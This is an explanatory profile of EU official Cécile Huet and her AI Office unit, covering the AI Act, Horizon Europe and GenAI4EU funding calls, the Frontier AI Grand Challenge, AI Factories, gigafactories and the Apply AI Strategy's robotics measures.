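# Cécile Huet's work at the EU AI Office: funding AI beside the AI Act

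## Who is Cécile Huet, and which part of the AI Office does she run?

Cécile Huet is a European Commission official who heads Excellence in AI and Robotics, the AI Office unit that funds research and innovation in artificial intelligence and robotics. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). It enforces part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, and promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. Huet works on the promotion side. Under one director, the office both funds European AI research and supervises the companies behind the most capable models, so a European company could deal with it as both funder and supervisor.

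According to Startup Luxembourg's speaker biography, *Cécile Huet*, she took a doctorate at the University of Nice Sophia Antipolis and did postdoctoral work at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Before joining the Commission, she also worked in industry on signal processing, the analysis of data such as sound, images and sensor readings. She has been in the same unit since its creation in 2004. By April 2015 she was deputy head of what was then the Robotics Unit, and Hauert (2015) interviewed her in that role for a podcast, *European Robotics with European Robotics Forum, Cécile Huet and Uwe Haass*. That October, Robohub included her in *25 women in robotics you need to know about* (2015), crediting her with helping a new wave of robotics projects succeed under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme of the time. Her slides for an October 2021 talk, *Robotics in the European AI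 Strategy* (2021), give her title as acting head of unit. Her May 2022 slides for *Towards a European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI* (2022) give it as head of unit.

### The AI Office and the law it enforces

Munch's *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reports that the Commission published its decision to create the AI Office on 24 January 2024. The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May, and the changes took effect on 16 June, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. Much of the Office already existed, and Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) described it as a restructuring of the old Directorate A of DG CONNECT. Huet's unit was twenty years old by then, though enforcing a law on AI was new work for the Office. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla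 Sioli to be in charge* put the planned staff at 140, including about 80 still to be recruited. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office.

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. Huet outlined the scheme in her May 2022 slides, while the law was still a proposal. The law forbids the riskiest practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and subliminal manipulation. High-risk uses come next, and Huet's examples are recruitment and medical devices. A company may offer these systems only if they meet the law's requirements and pass a conformity assessment beforehand. If a bot could pass for a person, users must be told that it is a bot. The remaining uses face no restrictions, and slides from the European AI Office (2026) list spam filters and AI in video games as examples.

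General-purpose AI models fit badly into such a scheme because one model can do many tasks. The large language model behind a chatbot can also translate, write code or rank job applications. The final law therefore has separate rules for the providers of these models, meaning the companies that put them on the market. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, while the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission can evaluate the models, demand information and corrective measures, and apply sanctions.

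The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The AI Office's full powers over providers date from August 2026. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that companies would from then on have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

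The Office opened with five units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. By mid-2025 it also had a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's review of the first year, *The European AI Office*. DG CONNECT reorganised more widely on 1 July 2025, partly to strengthen its AI teams, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*. It is unclear whether the sixth unit came out of that reorganisation. The European AI Office slides from January 2026 still list the original five.

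The table below follows the Commission's account of the first five units, which CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* reproduces. The names of the unit heads come from Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). In the table, GenAI4EU is a set of EU funding calls for generative AI made in Europe. An AI Factory is a centre built around a public supercomputer, and a regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting where a company can test an AI system before putting it on the market.

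| Unit | Work | Head in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the AI Act across the EU; investigations and sanctions | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | Systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models; testing and mitigation | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Support and funding for research and development; coordination of GenAI4EU | Cécile Huet |
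| AI for Societal Good | International work on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | EU AI strategy; use of AI by companies; AI Factories; regulatory sandboxes | Małgorzata Nikowska |
| AI in Health and Life Sciences | Health care and life sciences, as the name indicates | Unit added later |

### Two units with similar names

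Huet's unit is easy to confuse with AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, partly because it was called Robotics and AI Innovation and Excellence before 2024. EESC's *Presentations and Statements*, a list of talks given to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, names her as its head and gives the unit code as CNECT.A.1. The 2024 reorganisation dropped "innovation" from the name and moved "robotics" to the end, but this is still the same unit, since its code did not change. The European Commission's *Don't miss the Apply AI sectoral deep dive on robotics & manufacturing*, an announcement for a webinar in January 2026, still lists Huet at "Unit CNECT A1".

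The other unit now has "innovation" in its name. The Parliament Magazine's *Malgorzata Nikowska*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, lists Nikowska as still heading it, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Gaspard Demur* lists Demur as her deputy. Demur's team drafted the Commission's two main AI plans of 2025, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard*. Demur's statements about those plans therefore come from a neighbouring unit and are not evidence of Huet's views.

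The work of the two units is also divided roughly along the lines of two EU funding programmes. Horizon Europe pays for research and innovation, and Digital Europe pays for putting digital technology to use. The AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), which represents companies and researchers in a partnership with the Commission, included examples of both in *Info and Brokerage event 2026*, its programme for a January 2026 information day for applicants. The Horizon Europe calls covered AI agents for real-world applications and more agile robots for industry and services, while the Digital Europe call was for a shared data space for manufacturers.

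Huet's work lies mainly at the research end. CILabs' *Cécile Huet*, her first-person profile for the 2024 Web Summit technology conference, describes her unit as "in charge of the EU funding programme" for AI and robotics research. That is a little broad, because her unit handles only part of Horizon Europe, which covers far more than AI. Demur's unit coordinates two networks under Digital Europe: the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies adopt digital technology, and the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where developers try out AI products in realistic conditions. The boundary is not strict, however. In her slides for *European Way to Artificial Intelligence?*, Huet put both networks and both programmes on a single line running "from the lab to the market", with her own unit's research networks at the start.

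### What a head of unit can decide

Huet is a middle manager. Her superiors are, in ascending order, Sioli, the director; the senior management of DG CONNECT; and Virkkunen, the member of the Commission who answers to Parliament for the AI Office. As head of unit, Huet has some discretion. She organises the unit's work, proposes what the next calls should fund, oversees the resulting projects (a portfolio of up to €800 million, according to Startup Luxembourg) and speaks for the unit in public. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an idea in a funding call came from her, her staff or her superiors.

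Sioli's responsibilities are much wider than Huet's. *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits, lists coordinating European AI strategy, implementing the AI Act and international collaboration. It also lists coordinating AI research and innovation, which includes Huet's field. A director can therefore set priorities across both funding and enforcement, which a head of unit cannot do.

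Neither of them makes law or sets budgets. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states pass EU legislation and settle the EU budget. For Horizon Europe, the Commission adopts the work programmes, which set the topics and sums for each round of calls, after a committee of national representatives has voted on them. Member states also have seats on the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities and advises on how to apply the AI Act. The Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission as an institution. Although Huet's name appears on a slide about the Act, units other than hers do the investigative work.

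### Her time in the post

Huet had run the unit for at least two years when Agence Europe listed her among the heads of the new Office on 17 June 2024. The reorganisation changed the name and setting of her job more than the work itself. She was due to speak as head of unit at the Commission's webinar on robotics and manufacturing on 27 January 2026. According to the Commission's later summary, experts from DG CONNECT took part.

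The most recent dated evidence of Huet's role is from 2 September 2026, when she attended a robotics event in the European Parliament. *Intelligent robotics as the EU’s next strategic market*, an account by IIT, an Italian research institute that showed its robots there, lists her as head of Excellence in AI and Robotics. The guest list deserves some caution because it gives Sioli the title she held before the AI Office existed, but it agrees with every earlier listing of Huet, and nothing published since points to a successor. Sioli was still director in November 2026, when she spoke at a Commission summit covered in Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* on 3 December.

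### The public record of her views

Huet's post is much easier to establish than her views, because most of what she has presented publicly survives as slides. They show what she chose to present and how she organized it, but not what she said aloud, which is where speakers usually add their reasons and doubts. Slides can also be hard to date. *How is Europe shaping excellence and trust in AI?*, from her time as deputy head, has no date apart from a 2020 copyright line, which may belong to the Commission's template.

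Much of the wording also comes from the Commission. Huet's decks pair an "ecosystem of excellence" with an "ecosystem of trust", and her 2021 slides trace both phrases to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. Her later deck *GenAI4EU* has a slide on what comes next for the ecosystem of excellence, under the heading of the incoming Commission's political guidelines. When she repeats such language, she is presenting her employer's policy, as officials do. We can fairly conclude that she was willing to present it and thought it suited the audience, but not that she would have put it that way herself.

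Biographies and event listings are good evidence for her titles and dates, but even weaker evidence of her opinions. Neither the Web Summit profile nor the Startup Luxembourg biography contains an argument. The Web Summit profile is unusual in using the first person, but it is only two sentences long, and the second announces the €4 billion innovation package of January 2024. The Startup Luxembourg biography describes the same package in wording close to that of the press release from the European Commission (2024).

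Recordings are more useful where they exist. In the 2015 podcast, Huet talks about robots that help people and how the EU can fund the whole path from research project to application, but the podcast predates the AI Office by nine years and isn't relevant to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Webinar recording now available* summarizes the January 2026 webinar and links to the video. The summary combines all the speakers' points, so the one about moving from a technology "push" to an end-user "pull" could have come from Huet or any other panelist. The September 2026 event had a closed-door discussion, and IIT's account quotes a member of Parliament and the institute's scientific director but not Huet.

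Official documents about the unit show what the Commission wants it to do, so they are good evidence of her job but weak evidence of her opinions. Records of meetings with lobbyists and other interest representatives could also help. Commission staff in management posts publish information on these meetings, along with minutes, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. These records can show whom an official met, on what subject, and perhaps some of what the official said.

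Sioli's views, by contrast, are on record at length. *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) is the transcript of an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, about whether Europe is "only about regulation". Huet has no comparable transcript, and her director's answers can't stand in for her own, because Sioli was speaking for the whole Office, including enforcement, while Huet runs one unit of it.

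## What does her unit fund, and how does the money reach AI developers?

Huet's unit supports research mostly through competitive grants from Horizon Europe. The Commission sets a topic and a budget, groups of companies, universities and research institutes bid for the money, and outside experts rank the bids. Developers can also get other EU support, such as free time on public supercomputers. The large sums in Huet's biographies include money from national governments, private investors and other parts of the Commission, so they are larger than her unit's own funding.

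### The €4 billion package

Only part of the €4 billion innovation package of January 2024, which Huet mentions in her Web Summit profile, was public money. The press release from the European Commission described the €4 billion as public and private investment until 2027. The breakdown is in the European Commission's *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), a policy paper of the same date:

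- €2.1 billion from the Commission and member states for AI Factories, including new or upgraded supercomputers and work on AI chips
- €500 million from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe for GenAI4EU
- €100 million for start-ups through InvestEU, an EU investment programme
- about €100 million from member states, with Commission support, for shared work on language technology and digital models of cities

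These add up to €2.8 billion, which the Commission describes as "close to" €3 billion. The other €1 billion is private investment that the Commission expected its InvestEU money to attract.

GenAI4EU is the part closest to Huet's work. Its planned funding later rose to nearly €700 million across Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and the European Innovation Council (EIC), which backs start-ups and high-risk research. The calls listed by the European Commission range from biomedical research and cybersecurity to battery testing, farm management and inland shipping, and much of that is well outside Huet's field. Her Startup Luxembourg biography describes her unit as "at the heart of" the 2024 package. That is reasonable given the unit's role in generative AI research, but it doesn't mean the unit spends the whole €700 million.

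The unit has a portfolio of up to €800 million. A portfolio normally includes projects from several years, and some of these may have started before the package existed, so the figure is neither an annual budget nor a share of the €4 billion.

### From work programme to grant

Each grant begins with a topic in a work programme. Commission officials draft the programme, but researchers and companies have some influence through the partnership with ADRA. According to Startup Luxembourg, Huet's unit launched this partnership under Horizon Europe. The 2024 policy paper put its public and private funding at €2.6 billion for 2021 to 2027. ADRA draws up a roadmap for AI research funding. The Networks of Excellence, nine EU-funded projects that link AI and robotics laboratories, contribute to the roadmap.

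The networks have cost the EU over €100 million and bring together more than 1,000 researchers and 100 industrial organisations, according to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*. The first group produced close to 4,000 publications, and the networks also set up a doctoral academy. Their advice gives the Commission expertise it may not have in-house. It also gives likely applicants a say in what the Commission funds, although the networks don't choose which applicants get the money.

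The call text then sets out what a project should achieve, how much money is available and who may take part. Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on digital research funding, republishes these texts with its own notes. According to Ideal-ist's *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI*, a 2025 call on learning methods was open only to organisations in the EU and eight other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea. An applicant controlled by an owner elsewhere, such as the European subsidiary of an American company, needs a guarantee approved by both the Commission and the applicant's national government.

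Many calls also specify a technology readiness level (TRL), a rating from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to everyday use. At TRL 1, researchers have observed a basic principle, and at TRL 9 the finished system works in its normal setting. According to Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, projects that assess general-purpose AI under a 2025 call start at TRL 2, a concept on paper, and should end at TRL 5, a version that works in realistic test conditions. Huet's spring 2025 slides list an EIC competition with €50 million for start-ups at TRL 6 or above, which must already have demonstrated their technology.

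Applicants usually bid as a consortium, with one member as coordinator. Outside experts assess each bid individually, agree on a joint score and then meet as a panel to rank the bids. For one group of 12 topics in 2026, 218 experts assessed 312 bids, according to Ideal-ist's *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster in Apply AI prioritised sectors*. The usual maximum is 15 points and the pass mark is 10, but a pass is rarely enough, because grants go to the highest-ranked bids and the money often runs out after two or three projects.

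After the application deadline, the Commission has up to five months to tell applicants the outcome and another three to sign the grants. The 2025 calls opened on 10 June and closed on 2 October. CEREBRA-AI, a project funded to research learning methods, started on 1 June 2026, almost a year after its call opened. General-purpose AI changes so fast that a research plan can go out of date in that time.

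Huet's unit may not run these competitions itself. HaDEA, the EU's executive agency for health and digital programmes, announced the number of bids for the calls on learning methods and assessment, so it probably managed those calls. *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster*, a listing on the funding website DevelopmentAid, attributes another group of calls, which includes robotics, to DG CONNECT. Neither source names a unit within DG CONNECT.

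### Five calls from Huet's slides

Huet's spring 2025 slides for ENFIELD, one of the Networks of Excellence, included five upcoming Horizon Europe calls on generative AI and robotics. The calls' budgets total €170 million, half of it for robotics and industrial automation. Four of her five budget figures match the official call texts. The robotics bids that passed evaluation averaged about €40 million each, which fits the €40–45 million per project on her slide.

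The results below come from Ideal-ist's *GenAI4EU central Hub* and its pages on the other calls.

| Call | Budget | Bids | Sought by bids that passed | Bids funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning methods for general-purpose AI | €30 million | 22 | €202 million | 2 |
| Assessment of general-purpose AI | €7 million | 28 | €75 million | 2 |
| Sector challenges (2026 relaunch) | €45 million | 18 | €180 million | 3 |
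| Robotics and industrial automation | €85 million | 28 | €804 million | 2 |
| GenAI4EU hub | €3 million | 4 | €3 million | 1 |

Competition was strongest for the robotics funding. The cut-off was 15 points, the normal maximum, so the experts turned down some bids they had rated as excellent. The hub is meant to connect the many GenAI4EU projects with each other, with industry and with the AI Factories. Only one of the four bids for it passed the evaluation.

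The published results give numbers but don't name the winners, though some have announced themselves. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory in one of the winning projects, describes the planned system on its project page, *CEREBRA-AI*. The system would combine step-by-step logical reasoning with continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. The project's 32 partners, coordinated by the Greek company Neuralio, plan to test it in healthcare, transport, energy, environmental work and manufacturing.

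KnoWare, coordinated from Trondheim, Norway, is probably one of the two assessment projects. Its topic is blank in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, but it belongs to the same group of calls and its subject fits. The researchers want to detect early signs that a general-purpose model is developing a new ability. They plan to use methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, so that they don't mistake gradual improvement for a sudden jump.

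Money from the sector challenges reaches developers by a different route, through winning consortia that pass most of it on. According to Ideal-ist's *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster*, each consortium gets €15 million to organise a contest in aerospace, drug development or telecommunications. Twenty small companies or teams receive €250,000 each, and the best four receive another €2 million each. That leaves €2 million to run the contest. A start-up can therefore get EU money without being part of the original bid.

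The Commission cancelled this call one day before its October 2025 deadline, Science|Business (2025) reported. Euresearch's *Digital Call Cancelled*, a notice from the Swiss advisory service for EU research funding, gives the Commission's explanation that parts of the documents were unclear and could have led to unfair evaluation or legal uncertainty. In the original version, the four finalists would have joined the consortium midway through the project, but in the 2026 version they stay outside it and receive their money as third parties. The Commission may have made this change to fix the legal problem, although its explanation isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

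The new competition closed in April 2026 and had three winners, whose grant agreements are due by about mid-December. All five calls on Huet's slide therefore now have projects to fund, but €45 million of the €170 million is arriving at least six months late. Companies that had finished their bids in October 2025 had to adapt them and compete again.

### Earlier funding for large models

Huet's earlier slides for the EIC focus more on the models themselves. They list €50 million from Horizon Europe for extending large AI models to new kinds of data and new abilities, and €15 million for explainable and robust AI. They also list Digital Europe funding of €24 million for language technologies and €25 million for an open-source European foundation model, a general model that companies can adapt to their own uses.

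By spring 2025, robotics was the largest item on her list of Horizon Europe calls. The two decks cover different years and had different audiences, so this difference is weak evidence of a shift from building models to applying them. Both also include the same €50 million EIC competition for generative AI start-ups.

OpenEuroLLM is probably the result of the €25 million call for an open-source model. The project has €20.65 million of EU funding to develop a family of language models covering all the EU's official languages, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. Charles University in Prague coordinates 18 other participants, including universities, supercomputing centres and AI companies. The partners plan to publish the data and training resources along with the models, which would let smaller companies build on the work cheaply. The European Commission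 says the funding comes from Digital Europe, so the call's appearance on Huet's slide doesn't prove that her unit manages the project.

### The Large AI and Frontier AI Grand Challenges

Computing time can be worth more to a model developer than a modest grant. The Commission has offered it as a prize in two competitions, both under AI-BOOST, a Horizon Europe project that organises AI contests.

The Large AI Grand Challenge opened in November 2023 and attracted 94 proposals, according to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer centre that hosted some of the work. Four companies won: Lingua Custodia from France, Unbabel from Portugal, Tilde from Latvia and Textgain from Belgium. They shared €1 million and 8 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, each had a year to train a model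 with at least 30 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Afterwards, the companies had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

The Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 with the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the partnership that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. This time there would be one winner, who would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. The model had to have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) encouraged designs such as a mixture of experts, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model by using only some parts of it for each piece of text.

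On 19 June 2026, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn. Domyn, formerly iGenius, is based in Milan and run by Uljan Sharka. EUROPA is to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs as well as the world's best, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Trabucchi, in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, called the award a geopolitical decision as well as a technological one.

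There is little progress to report so far. In July, Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) described Sharka's trip to Brussels after the award. No finished model has followed, which is not surprising because a full year of computing time would run until at least mid-2027. The best models elsewhere will have improved by then, so a model that met the 2026 standard might no longer be at the frontier.

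It's unclear whether Huet had any part in this competition, so it would be wrong to call EUROPA her unit's project without better evidence. The Commission's announcements of the launch and the winner don't name a unit. AI-BOOST's Horizon Europe funding suggests a link to her field, but the Commission presented the challenge as part of the Apply AI Strategy, which Demur's team drafted, and EuroHPC provides the computing time.

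### Is the funding too small and too thinly spread?

This funding is small by international standards. The Commission's 2024 policy paper put worldwide venture capital investment in AI at €24 billion for 2023, with more than 90% of it in the United States. GenAI4EU's €700 million, spread over several years, is about 3% of that one-year total. Grants and venture capital serve different purposes, and European companies also raise private money, but €700 million is not enough to close the gap with the United States. Domyn described the usual complaint about Europe as "fewer frontier labs, less compute, slower capital", but thinks it overlooks recent progress.

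The money is also split among many organisations. If CEREBRA-AI received the standard €15 million, its 32 partners would get less than €500,000 each on average for work that runs until 2030. That is too little for a company to train a leading general-purpose model. Applying also takes work, and only 20 of the 503 bids in the group of calls that included learning methods and assessment won funding. Independent observers of that evaluation praised its fairness but suggested that experts examine more closely how applicants would carry out their projects.

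Part of the Commission's answer is that Europe's problem is fragmentation, so it is worth paying to bring organisations together. That is the stated purpose of the Networks of Excellence, and the GenAI4EU hub has a similar role. The argument is good for research, where partners can share methods and results, but weaker for training a frontier model, which needs a great deal of money and computing power in one place. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge seems designed with this in mind, since it has a single winner.

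Grant totals understate the support that a successful applicant gets because they leave out access to supercomputers. The 2024 policy paper estimated that this access could save a start-up tens of millions of euros compared with commercial cloud services, and that training could take weeks instead of six to nine months. However, few developers can win a large share of a public supercomputer, and EUROPA's prize is at most 2.5% of the network.

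The Commission also expects public money to bring in private investors and industrial customers. Huet's spring 2025 slide on GenAI4EU describes start-ups working with industrial users, attracting investment and gaining access to data, computing, algorithms and talent, in wording taken almost directly from the 2024 policy paper. Whether this works depends on what companies do after the grants end, and most projects from the 2025 calls have only just begun.

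## What part has she played in AI Factories, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy?

Huet has presented all three in public, and her unit funds research that supports them. There is no evidence that she wrote the Action Plan or the Strategy, or that she runs the AI Factories. Gaspard Demur's team drafted both documents, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, and EuroHPC is responsible for setting up the AI Factories. Huet is most closely involved in robotics, where the Apply AI Strategy relies heavily on Horizon Europe research.

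Commission departments normally comment on each other's drafts, so Huet's unit may have contributed passages on research or robotics, but no public document confirms this. Lucilla Sioli coordinates both plans, according to IHI. The European Commission's *Apply AI webinars* records that Małgorzata Nikowska, Demur's head of unit, explained the new strategy's overall vision when the webinar series on it began in November 2025. Huet spoke two sessions later, on robotics and manufacturing.

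### The Action Plan on Huet's slides

The Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. Huet covered it in her slides for the research network ENFIELD that spring, probably before 13 May, because they list an information day on that date as upcoming. The plan has five pillars: computing, data, AI adoption, skills and simpler rules. Huet gave most space to the first three. Skills appeared among the funding opportunities, as a €14 million AI Skills Academy, and simpler rules had no slide of their own. This emphasis may only reflect her audience of researchers, who had more use for news of grants.

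Her computing slide lists 13 AI Factories and up to five AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. InvestAI, an EU investment initiative, was to mobilise €20 billion for the gigafactories. The slide also lists a planned law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The main proposal for data was to set up "data labs" inside the AI Factories, where staff would clean and combine datasets for developers.

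Another slide shows these facilities as a chain from computing to adoption. Gigafactories train the largest models. AI Factories give developers computing power, data and expertise, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs help organisations use the results. Industry, the public sector and science are at the end of the chain. For example, a start-up might adapt a large European model at an AI Factory to read medical scans, and a hub might then help a hospital introduce it. The chain works only if European developers produce models good enough for users to choose over American ones.

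Huet covers her own field under the heading "AI 'made in Europe' from research to the market". She cites GenAI4EU there as the example to follow and mentions RAISE, a planned European body for AI in science. She also writes that ENFIELD's applied research in energy, healthcare, manufacturing and space "will contribute" to the Action Plan. This is the deck's clearest link between research networks and the plan, but she doesn't explain how the results would reach an AI Factory or a company.

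Several of the figures have changed since then:

| | Huet's slides, spring 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | 13 | 19, with 13 smaller branches |
| AI gigafactories | Up to 5 | Up to 7 planned; none selected |
| Money for gigafactories | €20 billion to be mobilised | €10 billion public and €20 billion private planned |
| Apply AI Strategy | In preparation | Adopted in October 2025 |

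### Are the AI Factories useful to companies?

EuroHPC added six AI Factories in October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. Each is a national "one-stop shop" for computing, training and technical help, according to EuroHPC (2025). There are also 13 branches, called antennas, which give developers remote access to the factories' supercomputers. Some are outside the EU, including in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Serbia, according to the European Commission.

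Start-ups, small companies and researchers use the factories free of charge. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by the European technology policy think tank Interface, describes the access rules. A small trial takes two working days to arrange. The next level offers up to 50,000 processor hours over at most three months, which would keep about 23 chips running throughout. That is enough to adapt an existing model, but far too little to train a leading one. Larger allocations last up to a year, after which a company must reapply.

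Interface examined the hardware, partners and locations of the first 13 factories. It concluded that they suit research on medium-sized models but can't support large-scale commercial AI. Eleven had a university or research institute among their partners, while just over half had a partner from the private sector or one whose job is to support companies. Nine covered at least five industries. HammerHAI in Stuttgart instead concentrates on engineering and manufacturing, the region's main strengths.

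The factories are also limited by their size. JUPITER, the German supercomputer, had 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, compared with 200,000 AI chips in xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Interface expects companies to use the factories mainly for prototypes and for adapting existing models. A growing company could then need more computing than a factory offers but much less than a gigafactory would, and would probably have to buy it from a commercial cloud provider. Even so, Tilde, one of the winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, has a model with more than 30 billion parameters that was trained on LUMI and JUPITER.

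In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) compared the regions hosting the same 13 sites with Europe's main AI centres, using data on patents, scientific publications, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most of the factories were far from the leading centres, and the host regions did little work together. Only the sites in Sweden and Finland had electricity prices comparable to those in the United States and China.

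The point about location is weaker than it looks, because most of the factories grew out of existing supercomputers, which limited the choice of sites, and developers can use the machines remotely. Being near companies does help with training and advice, though, and high electricity prices raise costs wherever the users are. Kyosovska and Renda also warn against depending on Nvidia for chips. LUMI uses AMD processors, but AMD is also American, so adding it as a supplier still leaves Europe dependent on American companies.

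Both studies assess the factories' design and surroundings rather than what companies have achieved with them. This was reasonable in late 2025, when several sites were still being built, but it makes the verdict on the factories' commercial value a forecast. Better evidence would be the number of companies that developed a product at a factory and then sold it.

The Commission doesn't appear to have replied directly to either study. The later plans for gigafactories address one of Interface's concerns by giving industry the lead and promising services for companies, but the Commission may have decided this independently. Kyosovska and Renda also suggested attaching research programmes on trustworthy AI to the factories. That would bring Huet's field closer to the factories, since ENFIELD already works on trustworthy AI.

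### The delayed gigafactories

In October 2025, Interface reported that the EU planned to select five gigafactories by the end of that year and had received 76 expressions of interest. The European Commission later planned to open the official call in the first quarter of 2026, but EuroHPC opened it on 30 July, for up to seven sites.

EuroHPC moved the bid deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for one of the call's two lots and to 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the extra time will let member states complete their budget procedures and commit money. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional, as Sedlák reported in *Sliby vs. realita*.

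Money is the main difficulty. The plan combines €10 billion of public funding with a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives maximum EU contributions of €500 million each for four projects and €1 billion each for three larger ones. These total €5 billion, so national governments would have to provide about another €5 billion. When the call opened, only about €1 billion had been committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026).

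The EU and member states would use public money to buy computing time, not just to pay for construction. This would give each gigafactory a large customer from the start and reduce the risk for private investors. However, most of the EU money would come from the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Investors therefore have to rely partly on funding that governments haven't yet agreed. In November, Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026) reported that the project had yet to take off because of the dispute over that budget.

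The plan has stalled, but the call remains open and companies still want to build. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, with operations starting within 18 months, so even without more delays, the first gigafactory might not open until the second half of 2028. The call specifies only three to four times as many chips as Europe's largest AI Factories have. Those factories have 25,000 chips, so the range is 75,000 to 100,000, slightly below the figure on Huet's slide. McNeil, however, still reported a minimum of 100,000.

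Executive Vice-President Virkkunen called computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to McNeil. There is no record of Huet commenting on the delays. Her slides show only that she presented the original target. Her unit does not control the tender or the national money it depends on.

### The Apply AI Strategy and robotics

Huet was presenting the Apply AI Strategy before the Commission adopted it on 8 October 2025. Her earlier GenAI4EU slides list it as an upcoming plan to increase industrial uses of AI and improve public services. By spring 2025, she was describing an approach based on use cases, meaning specific tasks for which an industry or public body could use AI. The adopted strategy covers ten strategic sectors and the public sector, and encourages organisations to consider AI early when they have a problem to solve.

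Its main robotics project is the European Robotics Catalyst, meant to bring together robot developers, researchers and companies that might use their products. ADRA's *From pilots to productivity* describes ADRA as the "primary implementing partner". Huet's unit is therefore indirectly linked to the project through the research partnership with ADRA.

ADRA blames slow adoption of AI-based robots on high initial costs, a shortage of skilled staff and equipment from different suppliers that doesn't work together. Buyers also lack reliable evidence of how well robots perform, and skills learned in a computer simulation often fail in a real factory. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, a page on the strategy's robotics measures, sets out three responses:

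- **Robotics Skills Qualification Centres** test whether a robot can do a particular task reliably. The first pilot was due by early 2026 at the EU's testing facility for manufacturing.
- **The Robotics Skills Booster** uses Horizon Europe projects to improve how robots handle objects, move around and interact with people. It builds on euROBIN, a Network of Excellence in robotics.
- **Sectoral Acceleration Pipelines** coordinate funding for research, testing, skills and deployment in fields such as advanced manufacturing and precision surgery.

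Suppose a manufacturer wants a robot to pick mixed parts out of a bin. A research project could develop the grip and the software, and a qualification centre could then measure how often the robot drops a part or stops. The manufacturer could use those results to judge whether the robot was worth buying. The pipeline is supposed to keep funding available between these steps, so that a promising prototype isn't abandoned when its research grant ends.

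Huet's unit is closest to the research step, while the qualification centres are nearer to Demur's testing network, so the whole pipeline depends on the two units cooperating. The €85 million robotics call on Huet's 2025 slides is part of the same effort. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes a 2026 Horizon Europe call for robots that can pick and place objects quickly and precisely and work safely with people. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* reproduces the call text, which explicitly links the call to the strategy's pipelines.

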